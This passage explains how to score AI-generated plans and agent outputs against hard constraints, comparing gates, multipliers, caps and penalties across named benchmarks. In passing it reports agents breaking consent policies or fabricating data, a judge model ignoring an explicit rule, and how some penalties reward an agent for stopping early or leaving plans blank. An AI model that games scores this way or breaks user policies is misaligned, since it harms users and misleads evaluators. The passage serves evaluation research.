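Many rubrics record only how important each criterion is. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software that grades with a weighted sum of criteria that can add or subtract points. They tested it on a benchmark of research questions whose rubrics average 14 criteria, with weights from 1 for "nice-to-have" to 3 for a "core finding". On a 14-item rubric, missing one core finding would lower the score by less than a fifth, even if every other item had a weight of 1. If an answer is worthless without that finding, a weight of 3 doesn't reflect that.

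Other rubrics give no weights and leave the grading language model to settle any conflict between criteria. To test how such judges behave, Pan and colleagues produced 4,200 pairs of answers to simple questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and scored each answer on five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion.

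Six small and medium-sized models received the exact results, so they didn't have to read the answers. They were told to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to call the pair undecided. They were also told not to invent weights or count criteria.

All six models were right whenever one answer was clearly better or the two were equal. When the criteria conflicted, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of pairs, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers to find the choices that did not depend on position. All 577 of these choices favoured the answer that passed more criteria, a rule the models had been told not to use.

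A judge that only counts criteria gives hard and soft ones the same weight. Suppose it compares the couple's $1,720 trip with a $1,500 trip that repeats a restaurant and includes no local speciality. The $1,720 trip is better on two criteria and the $1,500 trip is better only on budget, so the judge would choose the trip the couple can't afford.

Models that reason before answering broke the rule in only two of 9,720 judgments of conflicting results. But good reasoning can't make up for a rubric that sets no priority. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. It never named a winner when it had the explicit rule. Without any rule for trade-offs, it named one in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state its assumption.

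An explicit rule also depends on how the judge scores each criterion. Four people had agreed that the criteria conflicted for 23 pairs of chatbot answers. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments of these pairs. In those 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which rated one answer better on every criterion. Similarly, telling a judge that the budget is a hard requirement would not help if the judge added up the prices wrongly.

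Pan and colleagues did not test hard constraints. Their method assumes that criteria can compensate for one another, and they note that vetoes need separate rules. One of their results is still relevant to the question of labels. In a set of chatbot comparisons, people rated each pair of answers on four criteria, including "trust, ethics and safety", and also chose an overall winner. In 225 comparisons with a clear overall winner, people preferred one answer on safety and the other on the remaining three criteria. The published totals imply that the answer preferred on those three criteria won overall in 211 of these comparisons, or 94%.

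These were mostly ordinary conversations, so the less safe answer was probably not dangerous. The result shows that a criterion's name doesn't make it a hard requirement. "Safety" covers both a slightly less trustworthy tone and advice that could injure someone, and most people would reject an answer outright only for the second. A rubric should describe the failure that disqualifies an answer, such as "recommends a dose above the legal maximum".

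### Fixing the rule before the answers arrive

A written rule can still go wrong if the judge has to apply it in its head. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, turn the rubric into a small program before the judge sees any answer. The method has three stages:

1. A language model converts the rubric into a graph. Some points in the graph are criteria, and others are operations that combine them. One kind of operation is a gate, which can cap a score or veto an answer. Software checks that the graph can run.
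2. The judge scores each criterion, and ordinary code carries out the operations in a fixed order.
3. A fixed rule converts the result into a grade or a choice between two answers.

In one example, the program first combines accuracy with completeness, and then a safety failure caps the score so that no later credit can raise it above the cap.

To measure the effect of the graph, Chen and colleagues combined the judge's criterion scores in two ways, with the graph and with a plain weighted sum. The table shows how often the final grade, from 1 to 5, exactly matched the reference grade.

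| Set of answers | Weighted sum | Graph | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.3% | 50.1% | 5.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 40.5% | 43.8% | 3.3 |
| BiGGen | 41.9% | 44.5% | 2.6 |
| SummEval Relevance | 33.0% | 33.3% | 0.4 |

The graph did better on all four sets, although its gain on the last one is smaller than the usual variation between runs. The weighted sum was more often within one grade of the reference on two of the sets. None of the sets focuses on plans, and the experiment doesn't separate the gates' effect from that of the graph's other operations.

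The software that checks the graph looks only at its structure. If the language model reads "must cost at most $1,500" as one more item to average, the graph will run without errors but treat the budget as a soft constraint. A person should therefore check that the finished graph enforces each hard constraint. One check per rubric is enough, because the same graph scores every answer.

### Preferences marked as hard

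An evaluator who marks every requirement as hard to avoid hiding violations will fail plans that the user would gladly accept. This error can be large, as the earlier example of system D shows. Every one of its plans repeats a restaurant, so treating variety as hard instead of soft reduces its share of feasible plans from 100% to zero.

The more preferences an evaluator treats as hard constraints, the more feasible plans fail. Suppose a plan has to pass eight hard constraints, each with a 95% pass rate, and all checks are independent. About 66% of plans are then feasible. If the evaluator adds six preferences to the hard list, each with a 90% pass rate, only about 35% of plans pass, so nearly half of the feasible plans count as failures.

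Too many hard constraints can also leave no acceptable plan. In the MaxSAT example, the couple wanted both the better hotel and restaurant meals. If they marked both as hard, along with the budget, the solver would find no plan, even though they could afford the trip by eating picnics instead.

Lee and colleagues advise using hard constraints sparingly for another reason. Their users easily forgave a missed preference, but a single missed hard constraint could make them stop trusting the system. Some users also explored fewer alternatives when they had only hard constraints, partly because each check took about three minutes.

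Marking a preference as hard may lose the user a good trip, but they may be unable to pay for a trip they have begun if a hard constraint is marked as soft. When nobody can ask the user, it makes sense to treat doubtful requirements about safety, law and money as hard and those about taste as soft. The evaluator can also calculate the pass rate both ways to show how much the result depends on the doubtful labels.

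Whether a requirement is hard can also change during planning. Sun and colleagues suggest that planning tools let users mark each requirement as strict, negotiable or exploratory and revise the mark as they learn more. One traveller in their study moved the dates of her trip to catch the whale-watching season. A rubric that treated her original dates as a hard constraint would have failed the trip she came to prefer.

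## How should a hard constraint enter the score?

A scoring rule respects hard constraints if every feasible plan scores higher than every infeasible one. A weighted average fails this test, as the hotel example showed, and so do several rules that benchmark designers use instead.

Four versions of the couple's train trip show how the rules differ. The limit is $1,500, and a quality score from 0 to 1 covers the hotel, the food and the activities.

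| Version | Total cost | Quality | Hard constraint broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1,450 | 0.5 | None |
| Excellent | $1,500 | 1.0 | None |
| Overspent | $1,720 | 1.0 | Budget, by about 15% |
| Invented hotel | $1,500, according to the plan | 1.0 | The hotel does not exist |

The couple can take only the first two trips.

### Gates

A gate gives any infeasible plan a score of zero and scores the others on quality. *ORAgentBench* uses a gate for 107 tasks, such as freight routing and staff scheduling. The agent receives data files and a written brief, writes a program, and submits the program's solution. A hidden checker tests the format and the hard constraints first. Some tasks have several stages, for example when a disruption forces the agent to replan, and one infeasible stage makes the whole task score zero.

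Feasible solutions get a quality score based on a reference solution:

```
quality = 0.5 × (1 + improvement on the reference
                     / gap between the reference and the best possible value)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.
```

Suppose the aim is to minimise cost, the reference solution costs $1,000, and no solution can cost less than $990. A $1,000 solution scores 0.5 and a $990 solution scores 1. A $1,010 solution scores 0, although it is feasible and costs only 1% more than the reference.

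A plain gate therefore doesn't quite pass the test, because a poor feasible plan can tie with an infeasible one. *ORAgentBench* also records a reward that breaks the tie:

```
reward = (1 + 2 × quality) / 3   if the solution is feasible
       = 0                       otherwise
```

Every feasible solution now earns at least a third of a point.

The benchmark's main result is a pass rate, the share of tasks with a feasible solution whose quality is above 0.4. GPT-5.4, run with the agent program Codex, did best of the 14 systems tested, at 35.5%. Its published feasibility rates imply that it found feasible solutions to 61 tasks, of which 38 passed. Its solutions to the other 23 broke no hard constraint but had a quality of 0.4 or lower, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish them from infeasible solutions.

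*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also checks validity before quality. Its agents plan space missions, for example by deciding which satellite photographs which target and when. The checker recalculates whether the satellite can see the target and has the resources to carry out the plan. Invalid and missing plans get 0.

Their results show why a feasibility rate alone isn't enough. GPT-5.4 with Codex and Kimi K2.6 with Kimi CLI both submitted valid plans in all 35 test cases. On stereo imaging, which needs matching photographs of a place from different angles, GPT-5.4 averaged 68.91 out of 100 and Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25. Kimi K2.6's photographs were valid but often didn't form usable pairs. Wang and colleagues note that an ambiguous instruction about camera angles caused some of the failures on this task.

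Another system, MiniMax M2.7 with OpenCode, averaged 0 on designing relay networks, partly because it submitted valid networks that served nobody. Under a gate, a zero can mean an infeasible plan, a worthless plan or no plan, so the evaluator has to publish the feasibility rate next to the score.

### Joint success

Joint success is stricter about what counts as a result and ignores quality altogether. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, use it for agents that do office work in web applications, such as updating customer records. Each of the 375 tasks comes with one or more policies, for example that the agent must ask before it deletes a record. The agent gets credit only if it finishes the task and breaks none of them:

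```
completion under policy = tasks completed without a violation / all tasks
```

The three agents tested were all built on the older model GPT-4o. On average, they completed 24.3% of tasks, and 15.0% without a violation. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved at least one violation.

A small difference between an agent's completion rate and its rate of completion without violations doesn't prove that the agent is careful. WebVoyager had the smallest difference of the three agents, completing 12.8% of the tasks overall and 10.3% without a violation. Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough into a task for the policies to apply. WorkArena-Legacy's rate fell further, from 26% to 15%, but it still completed more tasks without a violation than WebVoyager did.

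The result also depends on how many constraints the evaluator attaches to each task. Completion hardly changed as the number of policies grew, but completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Joint success rates from benchmarks with different numbers of constraints are therefore hard to compare.

Joint success treats all violations alike, whether the agent opened a page it didn't need or deleted a customer's record. Levy and colleagues therefore also publish a "risk ratio" for each of six kinds of policy, which is the number of violations divided by the number of policies of that kind. Most violations concerned user consent or strict execution, which includes the rule against making up data.

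The rule also can't distinguish the plain trip from the excellent one. To do so, an evaluator has to add a minimum quality requirement, as *ORAgentBench* does, or score quality separately.

### Graded penalties

A graded penalty takes account of how large the violation is. *TREK* scores a trip's budget with an exponential penalty:

```
budget score = e^(−4 × overspend as a share of the budget)
```

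A trip that is 25% over budget scores 0.37, and one that is 50% over scores 0.14. The couple's $1,720 trip would score 0.56.

Such a penalty doesn't enforce a fixed limit. If an evaluator multiplied quality by the budget score, the overspent trip would get 0.56 and beat the plain trip, which gets 0.50. A steeper penalty would reverse this result, but it would still be close to zero just above the limit. At $1,501 the budget score is 0.997, even though the couple are a dollar short.

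*TREK* avoids the problem by using the graded score only to show where plans fall short. Its main measure is the share of perfect plans, and a plan is perfect only if it gets full marks on everything that applies, including the budget. GPT-5.6 did best of the 15 models tested, with perfect plans for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, while the median was 6.6%.

The benchmark gives a plan no partial credit if it books nothing, leaves out something the user specifically required, schedules most of its visits outside opening hours, or names even one flight, hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist. The researchers considered scoring the share of places and bookings that are real instead, but rejected the idea because one invented hotel in a long itinerary would then lower the score by only a few per cent.

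They also combine results in four categories with a geometric mean, so that a strong category can't hide a weak one. This works less well than a gate because each category's result is an average over many tasks. GPT-5.6 met all the traveller's needs on 50.7% of tasks, invented nothing on 94.9%, wrote a workable schedule on 86.3% and correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible requests. The geometric mean of these figures is about 80%, but only 46.2% of the plans were perfect. A zero in any category makes the geometric mean zero, but this rejects a failed plan only if the evaluator calculates the mean for each plan.

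### Multipliers

A multiplier reduces the whole score instead of taking away a fixed number of points. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, uses one for agents that answer questions from a simulated company's records. In some questions the agent has to work out what an employee could have known on a certain date. It breaks a rule if it opens a record that the employee had no right to read or that didn't yet exist. If *v* is the share of the agent's lookups and other tool calls that break a rule, then

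```
score = weighted average × (1 − v)²
```

At a violation rate of 25% the agent keeps 56% of its score, at 50% it keeps a quarter, and at 75% it keeps 6%.

The weakness is that *v* is a share of calls. An agent that opens one forbidden file in 50 calls keeps 96% of its score, however sensitive the file is. With another 50 harmless calls, it would keep 98%. In the published test of one DeepSeek model, a violation rate of 12.4% on questions about what employees could have known lowered the score from 0.468 to 0.359. But the penalty had no effect in one case with seven violations, where the adjusted score of 0.230 equals the weighted average without the multiplier. Flynt also reports the unadjusted score and the violation rates, which makes such discrepancies easier to find.

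Self-driving benchmarks use multipliers that respond to single events. NAVSIM, which tests short stretches of driving, uses this formula:

```
score = no collision × stays on the road
        × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12
```

If the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the drivable area, one of the first two terms is 0, so the whole score is 0 however comfortable the ride is. A collision with a fixed object gives 0.5 instead, which only halves the score.

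When multipliers build up over time, stopping early can score higher than finishing. The public leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator, used to multiply the share of the route completed by a factor for every offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that ran one red light in every tenth of the route would score 0.3 × 0.7³, or about 0.10, if it stopped after three tenths, but 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, if it finished.

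Version 2.1 of the leaderboard changed the penalty:

```
old score = share of route × product of the factors for all offences
new score = share of route / (1 + sum of the penalties for all offences)
```

Running a red light now adds 0.4 to the sum. The same car scores 0.14 if it stops after three tenths of the route and 0.20 if it finishes, so it no longer gains by stopping early. A single red light lowers the score about as much as before. Under the old kind of penalty, a travel planner could gain by leaving the last days of a trip blank, since every extra activity is another chance to break a rule.

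### Caps

A cap lets infeasible answers earn some credit, but less than any successful answer. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap in a benchmark on reasoning with conflicting arguments. Some of the tasks are similar in structure to plans, although they are not plans. In these tasks, a model receives a set of premises and rules and must add as few statements as possible to make a given claim win or lose. A program then checks whether the additions succeed.

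```
success:              0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, fewest statements needed / statements used)
failure:              at most 0.25, depending on progress
inconsistent result:  0
```

An answer that uses more than twice the necessary number of statements counts as a failure, so a success always scores at least 0.75. The rule passes the test by a wide margin and, unlike a gate, still distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

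If partial scores are averaged, a system that scores 0.25 on every task without solving any could match one that solves a quarter of the tasks and scores zero on the rest. Deveci and colleagues don't average partial scores across the benchmark, because the scores mean different things in different tasks. Their main result is the share of fully solved tasks.

The gap between the solve rate and the average partial score is much larger on the benchmark's uncapped tasks. With extended reasoning turned off, Gemma 4 31B solved 6.7% of the uncapped tasks that ask which claims hold, but its average partial score was 74.9 out of 100. On the capped "attack" tasks, where the model has to defeat a claim, it solved 8.3% and its average score was 10.5. These are different kinds of task, so the cap may not explain the whole difference.

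### Negative points

An evaluator can also subtract points for violations. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) does this for the first step of military planning, in which a staff reads its orders and intelligence reports and sets out the problem. Experts wrote 1,257 items for ten invented crises. A brief earns 9, 5 or 2 points for each requirement it meets and loses 5 or 9 for each listed mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

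```
score = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made)
        / total points available for requirements
```

A rubric might have three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one mistake worth −9. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44, and one that makes the mistake and meets no requirements scores −9/16, or −0.56.

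Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't raise negative scores to zero, because that would hide the mistakes the negative items are meant to catch. With that change, a brief with nothing right and one dangerous error would get the same score as a blank page.

The paper describes a −9 mistake as one that partial credit must not offset, but its formula lets partial credit offset it. The requirements for the ten crises total 7,196 points, or about 720 per crisis, so one such mistake lowers the score by little more than 0.01. All the listed mistakes together subtract 1,085 points, so a brief that met every requirement and made every mistake would still score about 0.85.

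A separate mistake count is more informative. Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest score of the 20 models tested, 0.574, and made an average of 3.5 listed mistakes per brief. GPT-6 Astra came fifth with 0.485 but made the fewest mistakes, averaging 3.1 per brief. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report both figures because a single critical mistake can matter more to a commander than its point value reflects.

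### The four trips under every rule

To apply these rules to the couple's trip, suppose there are eight hard checks and the invented hotel fails one. The weighted average gives half its weight to the share of hard checks passed and half to quality. The multiplier uses the share of hard checks failed as *v*. Under the cap, a feasible trip scores 0.5 plus half its quality, and an infeasible one scores 0.25 times the share of checks passed. The negative-points rule awards up to 36 points for quality and subtracts 9 for each violation.

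| Rule | Plain | Excellent | Overspent | Invented hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gate | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate with a minimum for feasible plans | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded budget penalty, gate for inventions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Cap | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
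| Negative points | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The excellent trip ranks first under every rule, though the plain trip ties with it under joint success. The plain trip comes last under the weighted average, the multiplier and negative points, behind two trips that the couple can't take. It comes third under the graded penalty, behind the excellent and overspent trips, and second under the cap and both gates.

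Larger penalties could fix some of these results. If a violation subtracted 19 points instead of 9, the overspent trip would score 17/36, or 0.47, which is below the plain trip but still above a feasible trip with a quality of 0.4. Negative points are safe only if each hard violation subtracts more than all the positive points combined. Infeasible plans then always score below zero, and how far below still shows how bad they are.

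If each plan gets a single score, the gate with a minimum is the simplest rule that passes the test. The cap is better if the evaluator also wants to rank infeasible plans, for example to choose which one to repair. Ranking them is also useful in training, where a reward of zero for every failure can leave a model with nothing to learn from.

### Tolerances

A gate can turn an overspend of one cent into a score of zero, so the exact limit matters. A tolerance moves the cutoff but doesn't remove it. If the evaluator allows the couple 2% extra, a trip for $1,530 passes and one for $1,531 fails.

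A tolerance makes sense when the data are imprecise. If the prices in a database are often wrong by 2%, nobody can know whether a trip listed at $1,510 is really too expensive.

The evaluator should apply a tolerance to each constraint separately, because a composite score of 0.95 could still hide an invented hotel.

Testing a limit on plans known to be good can show whether it is too strict. *TREK* has a minimum visit length for each attraction, but enforcing these minimums in full would have failed 26% of the timed visits in its own human-reviewed reference plans. The benchmark therefore never requires a visit to last more than 60 minutes.

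Another test is to lower the passing threshold. When *TREK* required 0.95 on every dimension instead of full marks, no model passed more than one additional task. Under the budget formula, the lower threshold accepts an overspend of about 1.3%, or $19 for the couple. The small effect suggests that few plans failed by a narrow margin, and so that the strict threshold wasn't responsible for the low scores.

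### When the checker may be wrong

Gates increase the effect of a checker's mistakes. In a weighted average, a false alarm lowers a plan's score by only the weight of one check, but under a gate it reduces the whole score to zero. Suppose there are eight hard checks, and each wrongly fails 2% of the plans that comply with it. If the errors are independent, about 15% of feasible plans score zero.

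The risk is larger when a language model does the checking. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared their judge with a panel of four military planners. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.49 and 0.83 for requirements but only 0.37 for ordinary mistakes and 0.21 for critical ones. On 22 verdicts about critical mistakes, the planners' majority found the mistake in 9% and the judge in 45%.

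Part of the disagreement came from confusing wording, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. The researchers later corrected 13 items. Still, a gate based on that judge's verdicts would have rejected far more work than one based on the experts' verdicts. The judge's errors do much less harm in a score that subtracts a few points for each mistake.

An evaluator can reduce the damage by using gates only for constraints that code can check reliably, such as a sum of prices, and sending the others to a person. If 60 plans out of 100 pass, 30 fail and the checker returns "cannot tell" for 10, the feasibility rate is between 60% and 70%. Publishing that range is more honest than counting the 10 undecided plans as passes or as failures.

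If the evaluator has measured the checker's error rates, the overall feasibility rate can be corrected. Let *p* be the share of plans that pass, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, both measured on whole plans. Then

```
estimated feasibility rate = (p − m) / (1 − f − m)
```

If 60% of plans pass, with *m* at 5% and *f* at 10%, the estimate is 0.55 / 0.85, or about 65%. This corrects only the overall pass rate, not the scores of individual plans, because it doesn't show which plans the checker got wrong.

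### Comparing plans in order

An evaluator who only needs to choose between plans can do without a combined score. A lexicographic comparison works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same:

```
Plan A beats plan B if
   A is feasible and B is not, or
   both are feasible and A has the higher quality.
```

This puts the excellent trip first and the plain trip second, and it doesn't rank the other two. To rank infeasible plans too, the evaluator can count the hard constraints each one breaks, as U-Define does when it lists plans for a user. The count only roughly indicates how severe the violations are.

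The method doesn't require deciding how much quality would make up for a loss of feasibility, so it suits a fixed limit. It works well for choosing among several plans for the same request and less well for ranking systems. Suppose one system writes 81 feasible plans out of 100 with an average quality of 0.5, and another writes 80 with an average quality of 0.9. A strict ordering would rank the first system higher because of one more feasible plan, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

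### A minimal report

For systems it is better to publish a few separate figures than to look for a perfect formula. Three are enough for most purposes:

- **Feasibility rate:** the share of all requests for which the system wrote a feasible plan. Missing and unreadable plans stay in the denominator.
- **Quality among feasible plans:** the average quality of the plans that broke no hard constraint.
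- **Violations by constraint:** the number of plans that broke each hard constraint, with the number of plans that the checker could test for it.

The first two also give the average score under a gate, because

```
average gated score = feasibility rate × average quality among feasible plans
```

A system with a feasibility rate of 90% and a quality of 0.5 has the same gated average, 0.45, as one with a feasibility rate of 50% and a quality of 0.9. The average alone therefore doesn't show which system better suits a user. Someone who needs a usable plan every time would prefer the first, while someone who can ask again after a failure might prefer the second.

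Comparing systems by the average quality of their feasible plans can also mislead, because each system's average covers a different set of requests. In this invented example, two systems each answer 100 requests, half with generous budgets and half with tight ones.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Generous budgets: feasible plans | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Generous budgets: average quality | 0.80 | 0.85 |
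| Tight budgets: feasible plans | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Tight budgets: average quality | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **Feasibility rate** | **50%** | **85%** |
| **Quality among feasible plans** | **0.77** | **0.71** |
| **Average gated score** | **0.39** | **0.60** |

System Q writes better plans than System P for both kinds of request, but its average quality is lower because almost half its feasible plans are for tight budgets, where even good plans are modest. System P fails most tight-budget requests, so they hardly affect its average.

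The same thing happens in published results. On the 34 hard tasks in *ORAgentBench*, GPT-5.4 found feasible solutions to 11, with an average quality of about 0.65. Qwen3.5 Plus found a feasible solution to only one, with a quality of at least 0.85. Qwen3.5 Plus would rank above GPT-5.4 if the ranking used only the quality of feasible solutions.

It is fairer to compare systems only on the requests for which both wrote feasible plans, and to report the number of those requests. For the two models on these hard tasks, that would leave at most one task, too few to compare their quality.
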